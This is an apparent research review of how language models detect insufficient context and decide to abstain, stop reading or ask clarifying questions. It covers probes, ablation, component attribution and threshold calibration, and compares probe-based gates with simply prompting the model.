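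Evidence from other properties suggests that a direction can pass the decoding and steering tests but fail the ablation test. An informal set of experiments examined refusals in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3. Steering changed the behaviour in all four cases. Ablating the difference-of-means direction reduced the behaviour only in the two Llama-3 cases, and it raised refusals in Gemma-2 by 3 percentage points. Logistic directions also clearly passed the ablation test in two cases, but not the same two.

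A cue that correlates with the label could explain these failures. Suppose abstention depends on the first coordinate of an activation, while the second tracks an irrelevant property of the unanswerable examples. If the class means differ by (1, 3), the difference-of-means direction is about (0.32, 0.95), which points mostly along the cue. An unanswerable question without the cue has activation (1, 0). Ablation changes this to (0.9, −0.3), so 90% of the signal that the model uses remains. In Gemma-2, ablation lowered refusals by 17 points after the experimenter removed the largest source of within-class variation and refit the direction, which fits this explanation. Four cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they make ablation a sensible requirement for any claim that a model uses a direction.

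Truth probes' readings can also shift with a model's answers even when the answers depend little on the probed directions. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar from the year 1500. The models then called 41 to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, and the probes' readings shifted too. Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on their answers by only 0 to 13%.

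### The components behind the decision

Another approach starts from the model's reply and looks for the parts of the network that produced it. Nguyen and colleagues did this in September 2026 for ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 examples each from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, which include passages, and KUQ, which does not.

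Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and counted all other tokens as the beginning of an answer. The commit–abstain margin is then

Δ = (highest score of an answering token) − (highest score of an abstaining token)

The model leans towards answering if Δ is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more.

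Because the final activation is a sum of the parts' outputs, the margin is a sum too. If d is the vector for scoring the top answering token minus the vector for scoring the top abstaining token, and c_k is the output of one attention head or MLP sublayer, then

Δ = constant + d · c₁ + d · c₂ + … + d · c_K

as long as we treat the model's final normalisation as fixed. A part with a positive term pushes directly towards an answer, and one with a negative term pushes towards abstention.

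Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts that matter by multiplying each part's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, first with an added pressure to close every gate and then with an added pressure to open every gate. They labeled a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

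Between 2.0 and 11.8% of the parts fell into one of these groups, with a median of 5.2%. The limited number of parts with gates, 72 to 87 per model, doesn't seem to explain this small share. When Nguyen and colleagues gave gates to four times as many parts in three of the models, they found at most three more that qualified.

The group names are easy to misread because they depend on whether a part's contribution to the margin is larger for answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether the contribution is positive or negative. In the paper's example, a part that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards an answer in both cases. Likewise, a part might count as "commitment-promoting" because it pushes towards abstention when the answer is missing.

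#### Early answers and late corrections

Nguyen and colleagues report that the push towards an answer builds up before the push towards abstention. They added up the contributions layer by layer for two groups of unanswerable questions, those the model answered and those on which it abstained. In both groups, the sum moved further towards an answer until about 80% of the way through the network. The sum for the abstentions then turned sharply negative, while the sum for the answered questions kept rising until about 90%. The answered questions also received a correction, but it was too late and too weak to change the outcome.

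The positions of the parts are consistent with this. Across the ten models, the two groups are almost the same size, at 216 and 211 parts. But in the first 70% of the layers, commitment-promoting parts outnumber abstention-promoting ones in every model, by a factor of 1.2 to 7.3.

This timing has a weakness because the sum counts only what each part contributes directly to the final scores. An early attention head that detects a gap in the passage might contribute almost nothing directly, yet still supply the information that a late head uses to produce an abstention. The results therefore show when the leaning towards abstention reaches the output, but the model may detect the gap much earlier. Lavi and colleagues' probes work well near the middle of the network, which suggests that it does.

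#### Removing and strengthening the components

Nguyen and colleagues then removed each group of parts and counted how many of the test questions changed sides.

| Parts removed | From abstaining to answering | From answering to abstaining | Change in the margin's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

In Qwen-3.5-4B, removing the commitment-promoting parts lowered AUROC from 0.73 to 0.40. Removing equally many random parts lowered it by only 0.069, so the commitment-promoting parts carry much of what separates the two classes.

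The averages for the abstention-promoting parts are less convincing because they depend on Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, where 53% and 45% of questions moved from abstaining to answering. In the other eight models, an average of 9.2% moved towards answering and 9.5% towards abstaining, so there is no general shift towards answering.

Removing "commitment-promoting" parts makes models answer more, which may seem odd given the name. By definition, though, these parts may be the ones that lower the margin when the answer is missing, which would explain the result. The counting method could also contribute, because it treats every token outside the list of 17 as an answer. If the removal damages the model and it begins its reply with nonsense, that reply counts as a "commitment".

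Strengthening the parts instead of removing them had effects closer to what their names suggest.

| Parts strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions abstained on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting, three times | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting, three times | 41.8% | 21.0% |

As with the steering by Lavi and colleagues, each change shifted the abstention rate in the same direction for both kinds of question. Strengthening the parts that promote abstention prevented some unsupported answers but caused about as many needless abstentions, so the models became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing when to abstain.

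Multiplying the commitment-promoting parts by 1,000 almost eliminated needless abstentions. But when the abstention-promoting parts were multiplied by 1,000, models still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions, more than at three times the normal strength. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting parts can't guarantee abstention on their own, however strong they are.

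That conclusion is doubtful. As they explain, a part multiplied by 1,000 outweighs everything else in the residual stream, so the next layer receives little more than that part's direction. No ordinary prompt puts the model in such a state. If the model then produced nonsense, it would again be counted as an answer, so needless abstentions would fall and unsupported answers would rise whichever parts were strengthened. The results at up to three times normal strength are better evidence, and they support the more modest claim that these parts affect how often the model answers rather than abstains.

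#### What the sum loses

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict answerability from the separate contributions of the selected parts. Its AUROC averaged 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin in the same test (elsewhere in the paper, the margin averages 0.811). A network trained on the same number of other parts averaged 0.757. The selected parts therefore carry information about answerability that the margin doesn't fully reflect.

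A sum can easily lose information in this way. Suppose two parts contribute +1 and −1 on answerable questions, and −1 and +1 on unanswerable ones. The margin is the same in both cases, but either contribution alone separates the classes perfectly. A simple classifier can recover most of the loss. Logistic regression on the same contributions raised accuracy by 10.6 points over the sign of the margin, compared with 12.2 points for the neural network.

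None of this shows that the separate contributions are better than a linear probe on the full residual stream, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test one trained on answerability. Their MERA baseline uses linear probes on activations, but trains them to estimate the model's error, and its AUROC averages only 0.628. The margin is also a weighted sum of the final activation, but its weights come from the model's vocabulary, while a probe can use whichever weights best separate the classes. Their strongest baseline is HaMI, a neural network that uses full activations from selected tokens and averages 0.838. The logistic probes in *Knowing When Not to Answer* average 0.94 to 0.98 within their own datasets, which suggests that a residual-stream probe would be a strong competitor, though the examples and most of the models differ.

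The two approaches could be combined, since a probe's score splits up in the same way as the margin. For a probe at some middle layer,

v · h = v · r_start + v · c₁ + v · c₂ + …

where the sum runs over the parts up to that layer. Researchers could find the parts that contribute most to the difference in score between answerable and unanswerable questions, and remove only what those parts write along v. If abstention then stopped following answerability, they would know both where the probe's signal comes from and that the model relies on it.

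## Using the score to abstain, stop reading or ask

A probe's score can be useful even if the model does not use the direction. The software around the model can use the score to decide when to withhold an answer, stop feeding in text or ask the user for a missing detail. Each decision needs a threshold for the score. A simple alternative in each case is to ask the model whether it has enough information.

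### From a score to a decision

A projection score of 1.6 means little by itself. Platt scaling, a method from 1999, converts a score s into a probability that the context is insufficient:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(As + B)))

The constants A and B come from labelled examples not used to fit the probe. With A = 2 and B = −1, a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.5 and a score of 1.6 becomes 0.90. If the calibration is good, about nine in ten contexts with a probability near 0.90 are insufficient. A logistic probe already outputs a probability, but with thousands of weights it tends to overfit its training examples and become overconfident, so recalibrating it on other examples still makes sense. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of the examples or the AUROC as long as A is positive.

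The threshold should depend on what the two kinds of error cost. If an unsupported answer costs U and a needless abstention costs N, abstaining is cheaper on average when pU > (1 − p)N, which gives

threshold = N / (N + U)

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If an unsupported answer is four times as bad as a needless abstention, it falls to 0.2.

The probability also depends on how common insufficient contexts are. Suppose a probe flags 90% of insufficient contexts and 10% of sufficient ones, and we run it on 1,000 contexts.

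| | 500 insufficient | 100 insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient contexts flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Sufficient contexts flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 90% | 50% |

The probe would have the same AUROC in both columns, but when only one context in ten is insufficient, half of its abstentions are needless. Most published results come from balanced datasets, so they resemble the first column.

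If only the base rate changes, we can correct the probabilities without refitting. We multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by the new base odds of insufficiency and divide by the old ones. A context with a probability of 0.9 on balanced data has odds of 9. With one insufficient context in ten, the new base odds are 1/9 and the old ones were 1, so the corrected odds are 1 and the probability is 0.5. This correction doesn't help when the scores shift between datasets, as they did on MuSiQue.

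The base rate of sufficient contexts in a real system depends heavily on how the system finds its documents. Joren and colleagues found that contexts were sufficient most often in FreshQA, where people picked web pages to support the answers, and less often in HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Cutting the contexts from 6,000 to 2,000 tokens made somewhat more of them insufficient.

Models often answer questions correctly even when the context is insufficient, so a correct verdict of "insufficient" isn't always a reason to abstain. Joren and colleagues therefore use a small separate model to decide when to answer, based on the answering model's confidence and a sufficiency rating. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The rating came from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model for evaluating text, but a probe's score could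 be used instead.

### Stopping early

When a long document contains the answer near the beginning, reading the rest wastes computation. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) feed the document to the model a tenth at a time. After each tenth, a classifier estimates whether the text so far is sufficient, and the model answers as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. The model keeps its earlier computations, so it doesn't process any text twice.

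Their classifier reads the outputs of individual attention heads, not the residual stream. They fit a logistic probe to every head and keep the five heads whose probes have the highest F1. They then train eight small classifiers on those heads, some linear and some built from decision trees, and average the best four. The combined classifier's success therefore doesn't show that sufficiency lies along a single direction.

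The tests cover six question-answering datasets, three with questions that need one piece of information and three with questions that need several. The table gives F1 for recognising sufficient text and the accuracy of the final answers on the shorter version of the data. "Asking" means prompting the model after each tenth of the text to say whether the context is enough.

| Model | F1, asking | F1, probe | Accuracy, whole text | Accuracy, asking | Accuracy, probe |
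|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.6 | 88.3 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 69.7 | 89.8 | 37.2 | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 87.2 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 91.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 59.5 |

With the probe, the models processed 1.33 times fewer tokens, or about three quarters of the text. Average accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.2%, a relative gain of 3.4%, which is the paper's headline figure. On versions of the data with up to 40,000 tokens, it rose from 30.3% to 30.8%. Each dataset has only 600 examples, 60 of them for testing. If the accuracies come from those test examples, the 1.3-point gain amounts to about five questions per model, so it is safer to conclude only that stopping early did not reduce accuracy.

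The savings in time are smaller than the savings in tokens. On long contexts, Qwen2.5-14B took 9.0 seconds per question with the whole text, 8.1 with the probe and 10.5 when asked after each tenth of it. At around 1,000 tokens, reading everything was faster.

#### How much length alone could explain

The F1 scores look less impressive given how the labels work. A stretch of text counts as sufficient if it includes the last piece of information needed, so longer stretches are sufficient more often. Xie and colleagues place the answers roughly uniformly through the documents, so about 10% of examples are sufficient after one tenth of the document and about 90% after nine tenths. They argue that the test is fair because it has equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient examples, but that balance holds only across all lengths combined.

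The following calculation is made here and isn't in the paper. Take ten documents, with the answer in the first tenth of one, the second tenth of the next, and so on. They give 100 examples, of which 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 are sufficient. A rule that ignores the text and calls everything from the fourth tenth onwards sufficient makes 70 positive predictions, and 4 + 5 + … + 10 = 49 of them are right. So

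F1 = 2 × 49 / (70 + 55) = 0.78

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sufficient" | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| "Sufficient" from the fourth tenth | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| "Sufficient" from the eighth tenth | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The probe's 87 to 91 is therefore about 9 to 13 points better than a rule based only on how much of the document the model has read. Neither the paper nor its appendices report this baseline. The probe's lead is larger when false alarms must be rare. At 90% precision, Xie and colleagues report a recall of 86% for the 1B model and 90% for the 8B model. The length rule's recall at that precision is 49%.

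The rule has an advantage over the model because it uses the fraction of the document read, while the model has access only to the number of tokens read. The shorter code contexts average 2,951 tokens with a standard deviation of 562, so the fraction can be estimated fairly well from the token count. The estimate is much less reliable for the shorter SQuAD and Natural Questions contexts, which range from 600 to almost 5,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues also show that the classifier's confidence rises steadily as the model reads, and they interpret this as useful information accumulating, but a classifier that tracked length would produce the same curve. Comparing only examples that had reached the same tenth of the document would separate the two explanations.

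The accuracy of the answers is better evidence that the probe responds to content. If the model read the first 75% of every document, it would miss the answer in a quarter of them, and accuracy would fall from 37.9% to about 28%, apart from questions it could answer from memory. With the probe, it read about as much text on average and accuracy did not fall. Perfect stopping would require only 55% of the text on average, so the probe could still improve.

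#### Asking the model when to stop

A newer study tests stopping rules that need no access to activations. Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows When to Stop*, have a model read a document in pieces of 24,000 characters and keep running notes. One of their tests hides a single fact in a document of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so they know whether the model stopped before reaching it. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on 250 questions:

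| When the model stops | Stopped too early | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| After a quarter of the document | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| At a random point | 32.3% | 67.6% |
| When it reports at least 99.5 out of 100 confidence that its notes suffice | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| When it says "end" rather than "continue" | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| When its draft answer is confident and stable | 1.6% | 98.0% |
| After the whole document | 0% | 99.6% |

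The last rule before full reading is their own method. The model drafts an answer after each piece, and reading stops once the draft has a high probability and has hardly changed over the last few pieces.

Asking for a confidence score worked badly on five Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which stopped too early on 8.4 to 45.6% of the questions. Two much larger models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, did very well when asked simply to choose between "end" and "continue". Neither ever stopped before reaching the hidden fact, and they used 36% and 41% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. On LongBench-v2, a harder benchmark of long documents, the same question reduced Qwen3.5's token use by 65% and its accuracy by 2.8 points, while Kimi used 46% fewer tokens and gained 0.8 points.

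Alyobi and colleagues don't compare any of these rules with a probe. But their results agree with the improvement from 1B to 70B parameters that Xie and colleagues found, and suggest that the largest models may not need a probe for this purpose.

### Dropping passages that don't help

Instead of stopping, a system can discard the parts of the input that don't contain the answer. *END* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the input into chunks, attaches the question to each and runs the chunks in parallel through the first 13 layers. A logistic probe scores each chunk at its last token. *END* then joins the highest-scoring 30% and runs the model on the result from the beginning.

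The compute estimate for an 8B Llama model with 32 layers is based on the assumption that compute grows with the square of the input length. A full pass over ten chunks then takes 100 units. Running them through only 13 layers takes 13/32 of that, or about 41 units, and a full pass over the three remaining chunks takes 9, for a total of about 50. In measured times, the method was slower than normal processing at 4,000 tokens (1.48 seconds against 1.23), faster from 8,000 tokens, and about twice as fast at 32,000.

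The system kept the chunk containing the answer 92 to 100% of the time, but this only sometimes improved the model's answers. Giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct the kept chunks instead of all of them raised F1 from 58.2 to 61.5 on Natural Questions with difficult distractors, but lowered it slightly on TriviaQA, from 37.8 to 37.3. Asking the model about each chunk sometimes worked better than using the probe. On the hardest level of a synthetic retrieval task, Mistral answered 90% correctly with asking and 78% with the probe, while Llama answered 20% correctly with asking and 68% with the probe.

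Jin and colleagues include the random-weights control that the passage-probe studies lack. Probes on untrained networks reached an F1 of 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 on trained ones, so most of the signal comes from what the models learned. The filter only ranks chunks within one input, so it doesn't need a score threshold, but it also can't abstain. It keeps 30% of the chunks even if none of them helps. It also scores each chunk separately, so it might discard a paragraph that matters only in combination with another.

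### Abstaining on single questions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* uses its logistic probes as a gate that replaces the model's answer with a fixed abstention when the calibrated probability reaches 0.5. The test uses 2,368 questions from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. The probe for each kind of question is trained on the other kinds, so the gate depends on transfer. Abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct, as does giving the right answer to an answerable one.

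| Share of correct behaviour | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| One-line prompt to abstain if unsure | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate beats the model alone by 0.15 to 0.21 but trails the prompt by 0.05 to 0.09. The gain over the model alone overstates how well the gate works, because half of the questions are unanswerable and a system that always abstained would score 0.50. For Granite and Ministral, the gate scores only about 0.02 more than that. With Qwen, the gate abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions but also on 64% of the answerable ones.

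The main problem is the threshold, which flagged none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions in Qwen and Granite but 94 to 99% of the maths problems. Raising it reduces needless abstentions in maths but can't produce any on SQuAD 2.0, while lowering it can produce abstentions on SQuAD 2.0 but adds needless ones in maths. With the best single thresholds, Qwen reached 0.603 and Granite 0.549, both still lower than with the prompt.

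This is a hard test for the probe, since the prompt requires no transfer. A gate fitted and calibrated on the same kind of question might well do better, because the probes rank questions well within a dataset. The one-line prompt is still the better choice for someone without labels for their own questions.

### Asking for what is missing

In a conversation, a system can ask a question instead of abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tests this on conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. Probes fitted to single prompts fail in dialogue, so the gate uses probes fitted to other conversations in the set. When the gate fires, the system adds an instruction for the model to ask one question about the most important missing detail. A second language model then chooses the unrevealed piece of the task that answers the question, and the simulated user replies with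 that piece word for word.

The next table gives the share of conversations that end with a correct result. Before the final answer, the recap prompt restates everything the user has said. The true-label gate triggers a question exactly when information is missing, and the random gate triggers questions as often as the probe gate does, but at random turns.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
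|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Recap prompt | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| True-label gate | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |

The gate detects missing information quite well. Between 74 and 88% of the turns on which it fires lack information, compared with 54 to 58% for the random gate, and it catches 68 to 90% of such turns. Timing also matters, since the probe gate beats the random one by 0.14 to 0.28. But the probe gate clearly improves on the model alone only in Granite and Gemma. It does significantly worse in Qwen, and the difference in Ministral could be due to chance. The gate never beats the recap prompt, and trails it by 0.144 in both Qwen and Granite.

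Better detection would hardly help. Even using the true labels raises success by at most 0.08, because a premature answer does little damage in this test. In the muffin conversation, the user has given every detail (6 trays of 12 muffins at $2 each) except that she will give a quarter away. The gate puts the probability of missing information at 0.35 and doesn't fire, so Qwen answers $144. On the next turn the user mentions the donation, and Qwen corrects the answer to $108. In every model, conversations with a premature answer ended correctly at a rate within 0.04 of the others.

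That result depends on a user who keeps supplying information and on scoring only the end of the conversation. A user who left after reading "$144" would have the wrong answer. The gate reduced the share of conversations with a premature answer from 92–99% to 23–69%. This could be valuable where the first answer matters, but the success measure does not reflect it.

Asking at the right time isn't enough, since the true-label gate does worse than no gate at all in Qwen. The remaining difficulty is in how the model uses what it learns. A gate that keeps asking until the user has nothing left to reveal does better than the true-label gate in all four models, at 0.72 to 0.92, but it can't be used in practice because it has to know how much the user has left to reveal. Its success and that of the recap prompt suggest that models do better when they see all the details together before they answer.

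The paper also tried to set the threshold by cost. Let an extra exchange cost 0.1, an unnecessary question a further 0.7 and a wrong answer 1, and let a be the model's accuracy when it has enough information. The expected cost of asking is then 0.1 + 0.7(1 − p), and that of answering is 1 − a(1 − p), so asking is cheaper when

p > (a − 0.2) / (a + 0.7)

For a = 0.8 the threshold is 0.4. The new thresholds changed success by less than 0.03 in three models and lowered it by 0.18 in Gemma. The formula gives a well-timed question a penalty of only 0.1, which treats the model as always answering correctly afterwards. The results for the true-label gate contradict that assumption.

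Asking questions also has a downside when the user can't answer them. In 62 to 77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining details could answer. When the user followed a fixed script and ignored the questions, the gate lowered success from 0.76 to 0.60 in Qwen and from 0.59 to 0.49 in Granite. The authors advise against using the gate as a safeguard.

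### When a probe is worth its cost

Asking the model whether its context is sufficient requires no labels or access to activations, so a probe is worth building only if it is clearly more accurate or needs clearly less compute. Luo and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for passages, using the same prompt for the direction and the model's replies. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction outperforms asking on average, but the difference varies widely between datasets.

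| Dataset | Accuracy, asking | Accuracy, direction from the same dataset | Accuracy, directions from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6% | 85.6% | 83.7–85.2% |
| RepLiQA | 87.0% | 95.2% | 89.4–91.3% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 58.9% | 79.3% | 74.4–77.9% |
| MuSiQue, full | 53.5% | 70.0% | 68.7–70.4% |

The direction has no advantage over asking the model on SQuAD 2.0 but a large one on MuSiQue, where the answer requires several facts and the model's own verdict is only a little better than guessing. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds. The direction benefits from a median threshold on these balanced data, but when Luo and colleagues ask the model, they take whichever reply it gives the higher probability. If the model is biased towards "enough", the difference in probability between the two replies could still rank the passages well. Applying a median threshold to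 that difference would be a fairer comparison and take almost no extra work.

A probe makes most sense for an open-weight model of up to roughly 10 billion parameters, on questions that combine several facts, when labelled examples from the intended use are available. It also suits systems that must check many prompts quickly, because it can read activations from a pass the model already makes. For a large model, or one behind an API, it is better to start by asking the model a well-worded question. In a conversation, a prompt that gathers the available information may help more than either a probe or a question.

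Fine-tuning can make a probe more useful. Luo and colleagues used only answerable questions to train small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The add-ons improved the answers but stopped the models from abstaining on their own. Using a direction to decide when to abstain raised the share of questions handled correctly by 23 to 48 percentage points over the add-on alone.

In the same work, an add-on trained for a different task lowered the direction's AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 from 0.836 to 0.782 in the 1.5B model, because it changed the activations used to compute the score. A small network trained to reconstruct the original activations raised the AUROC to 0.811 without new labels. The probe and its threshold therefore need retesting after any change to the model, even one unrelated to answerability.
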